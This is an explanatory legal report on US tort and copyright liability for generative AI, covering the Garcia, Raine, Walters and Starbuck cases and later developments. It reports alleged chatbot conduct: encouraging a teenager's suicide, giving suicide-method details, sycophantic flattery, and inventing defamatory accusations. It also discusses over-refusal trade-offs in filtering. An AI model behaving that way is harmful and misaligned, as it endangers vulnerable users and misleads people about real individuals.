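# Liability for AI outputs, copyright in training data, and the deployment of generative AI

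## What legal risks does a company take when it releases a generative AI system?

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce new text, images, audio or code on request. A company that releases one in the United States takes on two main legal risks. People harmed by the system's output may sue for compensation, and the owners of the books, web pages and other works that the company copied to build the system (its training data) may sue for copyright infringement. Claims over harm fall mostly under tort law, which lets injured people recover money from those who wrongfully injured them. Tort law consists largely of rules made by judges and varies somewhat from state to state, while copyright is a matter of federal statute.

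### From copied works to new outputs

A generative AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. As the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the weights start out random. The company that trains the model, called the developer, runs text through it, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. The Office gives the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it makes "people" more likely to follow "There are few", and so on through the passage. This process requires copies of the works, and the developer repeats it over an enormous collection. In 2022, Google researchers trained a language model on more than 2 billion documents,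 including 4 million books.

A language model produces an answer by repeatedly picking a probable next word and adding it to the text. This process doesn't check whether the resulting sentence is true, so developers add further stages, which the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They train the model on examples of good answers, reward it for responses that people prefer, and give it standing instructions in a system prompt. But nobody writes the model's weights by hand, and even the developer can hardly interpret them, so a company may release a model with a dangerous tendency that no engineer chose.

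Several parties may stand between the developer and the person who is harmed. A deployer is a business or professional that uses the model with customers, patients or the public. The user types the request. Third parties don't use the system but may be harmed by its output.

Suppose a company trains a model on medical textbooks and web pages and releases it as a health-advice chatbot. A user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot answers that she can. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. That episode, and others like it, could expose the company to these claims:

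| Claim | Who would bring it | What they would allege |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured user, her family if she dies, or a third party | The company was careless in building, testing or releasing the chatbot |
| Strict product liability | The same people | The chatbot was defective, whether or not anyone was careless |
| Defamation | A doctor whom an output falsely accuses | The output damaged her reputation |
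| Unfair or deceptive practices | The state attorney general and, in many states, consumers | The company misled people about the chatbot |
| Breach of a privacy statute | Users | The company shared their health information |
| Copyright infringement | Authors, publishers and website owners | The company copied their works for training, or outputs reproduce them |

### Liability for harm

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan regards it as the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach injured her, and that she suffered damage the law compensates.

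Duty is easy to establish in the warfarin case. A Lawfare article on AI developers' liability describes a general duty to avoid physically injuring people or damaging their property, which a company owes to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract. The duty is much narrower for emotional injury and purely financial loss. If the chatbot frightened a user with a false cancer warning, and the user lost only sleep and the price of a scan, they might have no negligence claim.

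To decide whether the company breached its duty of care, the jury asks what a reasonable company would have done. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *Built to Blame* that when a court treats AI as a service, the standard of care often comes from a profession such as medicine. The injured user would want the jury to compare the chatbot with a pharmacist, while the company would rather be compared with other software firms and would point to the tests it ran.

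A user who sues a company for negligence may find it hard to prove causation. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction on negligent product design, *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*, requires that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. If the company negligently skipped a round of safety tests, the user must connect the missing tests to her injury, for instance by showing that they would have led the company to fix the chatbot or hold it back. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that plaintiffs will often fail at this step because AI models are opaque, and that developers should face strict liability instead. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long relaxed the burden in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed a finding of causation where an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident,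 and that kind of accident then happened. This reasoning applies fairly well to an untested chatbot that approves a dangerous drug combination.

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. She must show that the defendant commercially sold a defective product and that the defect injured her. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the defect may be in the manufacture, the design, or the warnings and instructions. Manufacturing defects, which affect individual items in an otherwise sound product line, matter little for a chatbot that uses the same model for everyone. If a chatbot counts as a product, which courts have not settled, most of the argument is about design.

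*Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* set out an influential definition of a design defect. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a California building site when it seemed to start tipping. He jumped, and falling lumber hit him. His experts blamed the lack of outriggers, seat belts and a roll bar, while the manufacturer blamed his inexperience. The jury sided with the manufacturer, but the state's supreme court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous". Justice Tobriner (1978), writing for the court, gave plaintiffs two alternative tests and insisted that both concern the product, not the manufacturer's conduct.

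Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. Jurors applying this test consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been.

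The test determines what evidence the jury hears. Under California's model instruction on consumer expectations, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the judge first decides whether ordinary people can form minimum safety expectations about the product in the circumstances of the accident. If they can, jurors rely largely on their own sense of what to expect, and the manufacturer cannot use expert evidence to argue that the design was worthwhile overall. The warfarin user would argue that anyone expects a health chatbot to catch a well-known drug interaction. The company would argue that people have no settled expectations of a machine that predicts words, and would try to have the risk-utility test applied instead. It could then explain what other users would lose if the chatbot refused every question about medicines. She could propose an alternative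 design, such as checking each drug question against a database of interactions. In California, once she has shown that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, whereas most other states leave that burden with the plaintiff.

The word "strict" somewhat overstates this liability. Weighing a design against its alternatives is close to asking whether the designers were reasonable, and a California appeals court remarked in *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998) that strict liability and negligence merge in design cases. Ramakrishnan also objects that the word "design" suits AI models poorly. A bad tendency that arose in training and that nobody tested for is not recognisably a design choice in the way that a system prompt telling the chatbot to please its users is. Asking jurors about "an alternative design" then becomes an indirect way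 of asking how much testing the company should have done.

If a chatbot tells a user a false story about how a local cardiologist lost her licence, she could sue the company for defamation. She would generally have to prove that the chatbot made a false statement of fact that identified her, that the statement reached at least one other person, that the company was at fault, and that her reputation was harmed. Many states presume harm when the accusation concerns professional misconduct. A private person usually has to show only negligence, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is a hard test to apply when no human wrote or reviewed the statement. The company might invoke Section 230, the 1996 statute under which courts do not treat online services as the publisher of content that others supply.

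Some statutory claims don't require bodily injury. Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so a state attorney general could take action against a chatbot company that advertises advice "as safe as your doctor's". California also restricts what businesses may do with medical information in apps designed to store it, and lets patients sue. Users have sued under that law against the makers of Flo, a period-tracking app, and Whoop, a fitness band. The main federal health-privacy rule probably would not apply to the chatbot company, because the rule covers insurers, healthcare providers, clearinghouses and their business associates.

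### Copyright

Copyright gives authors exclusive rights in their works, including the right to make copies. The US Copyright Act, as published on govinfo, covers original works "fixed in any tangible medium of expression" and excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation. A textbook's author owns the way the book explains that ibuprofen and warfarin interact badly, but not the fact itself.

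The Copyright Act's definition of a copy covers any material object that holds a work in a form people can perceive "either directly or with the aid of a machine" (govinfo, 2011), so a file on a company's server qualifies. The Copyright Office considers separately whether infringement might occur in collecting and preparing the data, in training, in retrieval (where the system looks up documents while composing an answer) and in outputs. To prove that an output infringes, the copyright owner must show both actual copying and a result "substantially similar" to the original, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026). The work's presence in the training data helps to prove the copying. An answer is probably safe if it gives the textbook's advice in other words, but probably not if it reproduces two of the book's pages.

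For the training copies, the company's main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Section 107 of the Act, again on govinfo, mentions purposes such as criticism, teaching and research, and then directs courts to four factors:

1. **The purpose and character of the use**, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask here whether the use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from that of the original. The chatbot is a commercial service, but the company copied the textbook to extract patterns of language and not to sell copies of it.
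2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Courts allow more copying from factual works, such as a table of drug doses, than from novels.
3. **The amount and substantiality of the portion used**, relative to the whole work. The company copied entire books.
4. **The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.** Students might consult the chatbot and stop buying the textbook. The publisher might also have sold the company a licence.

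Courts weigh the four fair use factors together instead of counting how many favor each side. The Supreme Court has called the doctrine "flexible" and described the fourth factor, the effect on the market for the original work, as the most important. In 2023 it cautioned that transformativeness is a matter of degree.

### How the two risks differ

Every conversation with a generative AI system could cause an injury, so the company's exposure to liability for outputs grows with use. Even a failure that occurs once in a million answers will happen if enough people ask. While the company runs the model itself, it can reduce this exposure at any time by rewriting the system prompt, retraining the model, filtering questions about medicines or withdrawing the chatbot. If it publishes the weights, other people have copies that it can neither repair nor recall. Ramakrishnan adds that a company that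 looks hard for failures creates records that a plaintiff can later use against it, which gives a narrowly self-interested developer some reason not to look.

A company that trains a chatbot on copyrighted books takes on legal risk when it copies them, before anyone uses the chatbot. If that copying was not fair use, improving the chatbot's answers will not remove the liability. One training run can involve millions of works, whose owners may sue together in a class action, where a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. They may also seek statutory damages, which are sums per infringed work that require no proof of loss. More users do not increase the number of works copied for training, but outputs that reproduce protected passages create new copyright claims for as long as the chatbot runs. For its next model, the company can license the works or leave them out.

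### How much weight a ruling carries

Copyright owners have filed more than 150 suits against AI companies in the United States, by one count that the Congressional Research Service cites, and injury suits are increasing too. Few of these cases have progressed far, and the meaning of a result depends heavily on the stage the case has reached.

The company usually starts by filing a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then give her a remedy. If the warfarin user survives this motion, her case continues, but nobody has yet found that the chatbot was defective. The two sides then exchange documents and question witnesses. Either may ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial, which the judge can grant if the key facts are not in dispute. Otherwise a jury hears the evidence and returns a verdict,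 unless the parties settle first or agree to have a judge decide.

A trial judge's ruling binds the parties to the case. Other judges, even in the same courthouse, may find it persuasive but are free to disagree. In June 2025 two judges of the federal trial court for Northern California ruled on summary judgment that training on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but they differed sharply over what counts as harm to the market. An appeals court's precedent binds the trial courts beneath it. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected a fair use defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had copied summaries of court cases to train a legal search tool. That decision does not bind judges in California, and the court noted that the ROSS system was not generative.

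Tort claims add further uncertainty because each state's supreme court has the final word on that state's tort law. A federal judge who decides whether a chatbot is a product under Florida law is therefore predicting what Florida's courts would hold. In the first major ruling on a chatbot injury, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida made such a prediction in allowing product liability claims to survive a motion to dismiss. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had weighed the evidence.

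## When a chatbot contributes to an injury, does product liability law apply?

So far the answer is a qualified yes. The federal trial judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. That ruling was on a motion to dismiss, and no jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot was defective or caused a death. Causation will probably be harder to prove than that a chatbot is a product, because in most of these cases the last act was a suicide or a crime. The accounts below of chatbot conversations come from plaintiffs, and no court has tested them.

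### What Megan Garcia alleged

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with characters generated by a language model. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and set up Character Technologies that November.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, according to the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The app was then rated for ages twelve and over. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes in romantic or sexual terms, and also to one presented as a licensed therapist. He quit his basketball team and his schoolwork declined. A human therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His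 parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked his favourite character what it would think if he could "come home right now". The reply urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Judge Anne Conway dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present. The judge allowed her claims for strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment to proceed.

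Google stayed in the case too. Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated at Google and that Google later supplied the specialised computing power the app needed to run. Conway held that, if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component or for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. She distinguished this from a 2023 Supreme Court case about Twitter, whose services were open to everyone on the same terms.

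### A product or a service

Strict liability requires a product, and the legal text that Florida's courts follow gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but no definition. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in video games and films, which had allegedly led a teenager to shoot his classmates, were not products. Judges have split over whether social media platforms are products. One California state judge thought Facebook was closer to a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined the platforms feature by feature and found some comparable to physical goods.

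Conway also drew on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The state judge treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not an idea expressed in it. Garcia objected to sexual messages and remarks about suicide, but also to the app's design: it lacked age checks and a way to report problems, users could not screen out indecent content, and characters were programmed to stutter and write "Uhm". Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from such design defects, and not from ideas or expressions within the app.

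The line between design and content is much easier to draw for Lyft than for a chatbot. A ride app can distract a driver whatever words are on the screen, but a chatbot does its harm through words, which the company designed it to produce. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken far enough, that reasoning would turn every complaint about content into a complaint about design. Missing age checks clearly count as design. A character's insistence that it is a real person could count as either, and a later court might accept Conway's distinction and still exclude the messages that a family most wants a jury to read.

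No appeals court has reviewed the ruling. Conway refused to certify an immediate appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle with several families, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The agreements covered Garcia's suit and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court papers did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Conway's court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

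OpenAI contests the same point in California, where its filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", the National Law Review reports. Winning that argument would defeat strict liability but not negligence. (Conway also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and companies may yet invoke Section 230; both defences get their own section.)

### The alleged defect

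In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *Complaint* (2025) set out the theory that many later plaintiffs have adopted. Their son Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, and by late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety and thoughts of suicide. The Raines allege that ChatGPT affirmed his feelings, gave him detailed information about suicide methods over the following months, and offered to draft his suicide note. Adam died on 11 April 2025, aged 16.

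The Raines do not describe this as a malfunction. They say ChatGPT worked as OpenAI intended, and they locate the defect in features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used:

- a memory that kept personal details from one conversation to the next
- humanlike expressions of empathy
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with users and flatter them
- replies that invited the user to keep talking
- availability at any hour

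The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o in May 2024. They plead design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so their case would not end if the court ruled that the chatbot is not a product.

Seven more suits against OpenAI, four over deaths and three by people who survived, repeat this list of features almost word for word. The plaintiffs asked the California courts to put these cases and the Raines' before a single judge. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco County Superior Court granted it in an *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, which covers twelve cases under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). He paused all of them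 and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. He didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective, and there appears to be no later ruling on either point.

Coordinating the cases saves both sides from arguing the same points in several counties, but the injuries still differ. Plaintiffs who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions will probably need experts to show that a chatbot can do this to people in general, and then evidence that it did so to them. A parent with a record of a child's messages about suicide needs less scientific evidence but faces a dispute over who is responsible for the suicide.

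### Duty

The law seldom requires anyone to prevent another person's suicide. Florida makes an exception for those who take custody of someone, such as a hospital with a confined patient. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had custody of Sewell. She argued that its control over an app aimed at minors was enough to create the duty, but Conway found no legal authority for that argument.

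Conway found a duty on other grounds. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a company whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must take precautions if it can control the risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the danger, citing, for example, Google employees' warning that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Conway held that, on those allegations, releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

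In California, *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is a useful precedent for OpenAI. The parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the church whose pastors had counselled him, and the state's supreme court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer him to one. A software company might seem to have even less of a duty than a pastor who knows a man is suicidal. The Raines' best reply is that they accuse OpenAI of more than failing to rescue Adam. They say its product supplied the information he used and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed. Courts have been more willing to find a duty when the defendant helped create the danger.

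### Causation when the user dies by suicide

Even when a defect was a substantial factor in a death, the defendant can argue that a later event was so independent that the defendant should not be liable. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause, and courts traditionally regarded suicide as one.

The traditional rule has exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself, but is liable if the negligence brought on an impulse he could not control. The court held that a defendant who meant to cause serious distress is liable if the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the suicide. Many courts also refuse to let a defendant avoid liability by relying on an event it had a duty to guard against, as when a hospital neglects a patient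 on suicide watch. In *Garcia*, Conway did not decide whether Sewell's suicide broke the chain of causation.

OpenAI made causation central to its November 2025 answer in the Raine case. It argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also blamed his death at least partly on misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms of use barred anyone under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and all users from using it for self-harm or getting around its safety measures.

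The argument about Adam's earlier condition is the strongest of these, and the argument from the terms is weaker. In California, misuse defeats a strict liability claim only if it was too extraordinary for the maker to foresee, and a maker could foresee that a sixteen-year-old would confide in a chatbot he uses for homework. Minors can also generally cancel their contracts, and Garcia sought to cancel any that Sewell had entered into. Still, a jury may divide responsibility for foreseeable misuse between the user and the company, which would reduce the damages.

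In response, plaintiffs can offer an unusual kind of evidence, a chat log that records the user's messages, the system's replies and the time of each. When parents blamed a song or a film for a suicide, nobody could show what the teenager had been thinking as he listened. Sewell's final exchange took place moments before his death, and Adam's a few hours before his. The allegation about the sign Adam wanted to leave for his family especially helps the Raines because it suggests a specific way a different reply might have saved him.

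ChatGPT's memory feature helps the Raines argue that Adam's death was foreseeable. A stranger who gets one ambiguous question about a drug overdose can plausibly say he didn't know why the person was asking. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT retained intimate details about Adam over months, and that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline without ever stopping the conversations. If they prove that, OpenAI will find it hard to call his death unforeseeable. That would not prove that the memory feature made Adam worse, which is a separate question for psychiatric experts.

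OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. This admission partly answers the point about the 100 referrals. The Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources, but they say these were perfunctory and came with detailed answers about methods. Both accounts of the log could be accurate, and a jury would have to decide whether a helpline number counts as a working safeguard when the same reply contains the information it was supposed to withhold.

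Failure-to-warn claims raise a separate causation problem. In Florida, the claim fails if the plaintiff ignored existing warnings or already knew the risk. Character Technologies' side argued that Garcia should have to show that she habitually monitored her son's technology or read warnings. Judge Conway required her only to allege that she would have kept him off the app had she known the danger, though at trial she would have had to convince a jury of this.

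Suits over bad medical advice are simpler. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT's health advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI can argue that he should have seen a doctor, but nobody in that story intended harm, and delay in treating a clot is an ordinary kind of medical causation.

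### When the user attacks somebody else

When a third party commits a crime, the link between the chatbot and the injury is more remote, since the victim may never have used the chatbot. Foreseeability usually decides these cases. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers raced to catch him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's supreme court upheld a verdict against the station because such a contest would predictably encourage reckless driving. In *James v. Meow Media*, by contrast, the court held that the makers of the games and films could not have foreseen the Kentucky school shooting, since they knew nothing about the boy.

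A chatbot company falls between these two defendants. It sells to the public, as a film studio does, but its system reads each user's messages and answers them individually.

Two pending cases raise the issue. One concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, and the suit alleges that ChatGPT played a role in both deaths. OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss or pause the suit in favour of related state cases. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A federal court may stand aside for a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg found that the state cases would not resolve all the claims, partly because the alleged harms differed. His decision concerned which court should hear the dispute and left open whether a company is responsible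 for a killing by a deluded user.

The other case arises from the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss her suit. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet. Much will depend on what the gunman typed. OpenAI would be in roughly the same position as the film-makers if he asked only general questions about guns or past shootings, but its claim of ignorance would be hard to sustain if he stated a plan with a place and a time.

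### Could the company have built it more safely?

A safer alternative design for a car might have a stronger fuel tank, but it is less obvious what an engineer should have changed in a language model, because even the developer can hardly interpret its weights. A defendant can fairly say that no line of code caused the reply, and that retraining the model to prevent it might have made other replies worse.

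This defence is much stronger for the model than for the app around it. People write the code that checks ages, limits session length, stores memories, alerts a parent or ends a conversation, and Garcia and the Raines attack several features of this kind. Sycophancy is an intermediate case. It emerges in training, but OpenAI evidently has some control over it, since the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too flattering.

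A safer design also has drawbacks for other users, which a jury applying the risk-utility test should weigh. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand involves a person in danger, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would catch 950 dangerous ones and flag 9,990 harmless ones. The people wrongly flagged would include nurses checking toxic doses, novelists, and people who want to talk about a relative's suicide. If the chatbot refused every flagged conversation, it would wrongly turn away about ten people for each one it might protect. Some of them would be lonely people whom talking was helping.

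But refusal is the most disruptive response to a flag. Adding a helpline number would barely inconvenience the novelist. A company could also reserve stronger measures, such as ending the conversation or contacting a parent, for accounts where warning signs have built up over weeks. A filter is much more accurate when it considers a whole history instead of one message, and the Raines allege that OpenAI had such a history. The objection about harmless requests therefore seems fairly weak in their case. It would be stronger in a suit over a single answer to a user who had shown no sign of distress.

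In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that early rulings like Conway's encourage lawyers to bring more suits. He warns that these suits may give plaintiffs false hope if the theory eventually fails, or destroy the AI industry if it succeeds. The second prediction looks overstated for the largest developers, which can afford to fight or settle, but it is more plausible for a small company with a single product.

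### Suits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The suits are separate but share lawyers and long passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The cases are too new to have produced significant rulings.

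These suits avoid much of the causation problem. A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers can usually seek penalties and a court order without proving that the deception led to a particular death. Garcia had to connect the deception to Sewell's death even for her deceptive-practices claim. Conway noted that Garcia never alleged that Sewell believed his therapist character was licensed, but the claim survived because Garcia did allege that he thought the characters were real.

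### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited its high costs first and potential litigation liabilities second. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also attributes the failure to development costs and puts the debts at more than $50 million. Lawsuits evidently contributed, but nobody outside the case can tell how much because the settlement terms are secret.

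In Character.AI's bankruptcy auction, an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash and that the court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December on whether to approve the sales. Several state attorneys general had already intervened to ask for protections for children, according to State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

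Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid injury claims are generally grouped with its other unsecured creditors. The buyer in a bankruptcy sale often takes the business free of old claims. The cash from the two bids is less than the reported debts, so anyone with an unsettled claim against Character Technologies may recover little even if a court finds that its app was a defective product. Conway's ruling on Google is therefore more important than it looked in 2025, because a family with such a claim would need a second defendant that can pay.

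## Is an AI company legally the speaker of what its system says?

A newspaper is responsible for the articles it prints, while a website usually isn't responsible for comments that strangers post on it. An AI company is like the newspaper because its own system composes the text, but like the website because nobody at the company reads the text before the user does. Someone who sues the company for defamation has to show that the false sentence was the company's statement. If the company relies on Section 230, it has to argue that another person supplied the sentence. If it relies on the constitutional right to free speech, it argues almost the opposite, that the output is its own speech, or at least speech that its users have a right to receive.

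No American court appears yet to have awarded damages for a false statement that an AI system made up, or to have granted Section 230 immunity for one.

### Three American defamation suits

The radio host Mark Walters brought the first suit over a made-up output, against OpenAI, according to Gibson Dunn (2025), OpenAI's law firm in the case. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that Walters was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group. The journalist disproved the claim within about 90 minutes and never published it, the ABA Journal reports. A county judge in Georgia granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025.

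*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the ruling for OpenAI. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show any damage.

The part of the ruling about the reader relied on warnings. The journalist had seen notices that ChatGPT could be wrong, and OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat output as "a sole source of truth", according to the think tank AEI. If a standing disclaimer were always enough, a company could use one to escape nearly every defamation suit. But the ruling can be read more narrowly, because this reader was a journalist who could check the claim and quickly did. A homeowner looking up a builder might see the same warning and still believe the answer.

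Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Google, and his case has survived a motion to dismiss. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware Superior Court's opinion of 24 July, took his allegations as true in deciding the motion. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee wrote to him about it. In early February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Later that month the employee told him that she had failed to fix the problem and had resigned. In July and August 2025 Starbuck sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. He is suing over 22 outputs from the weeks that followed, which included accusations that he had committed rape, joined the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that the outputs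 are true.

Google cited the Georgia ruling and its own disclaimers. Judge Adams answered that Walters had lost after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she had no evidence yet of what Google's disclaimers said or who saw them. Delaware also has a lower standard for complaints, which need only state a possible claim rather than the plausible one that federal courts require.

Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot admitted giving falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users, and admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constant falsehood. Applying the same low bar, Adams let both allegations stand because the admissions might be accurate. They are still poor evidence. A language model can produce an exact-looking number without access to usage records,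 so Starbuck will need Google's own logs to prove how many people saw the outputs.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its search results. The overview allegedly said that the state's attorney general had sued the company over its sales practices, and it cited pages that contained no such claim. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract as a result, according to the complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River is probably a private figure and seems able to document the business it lost. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late. No court appears to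 have ruled yet on whether the overview was defamatory.

### Fault when nobody knew of the sentence

Fault in defamation law usually depends on what the person who wrote or approved a statement knew about it. When a chatbot generates a false accusation, no one wrote or approved it, so a plaintiff has to look for fault in how the company built and ran the system.

A private plaintiff usually needs to prove only negligence, which is feasible. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the Georgia court compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher of typical skill and experience. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led its industry in reducing mistakes. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it knew ChatGPT made errors and ran it anyway. The court replied that this would be strict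 liability, because no amount of care could have protected the company (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

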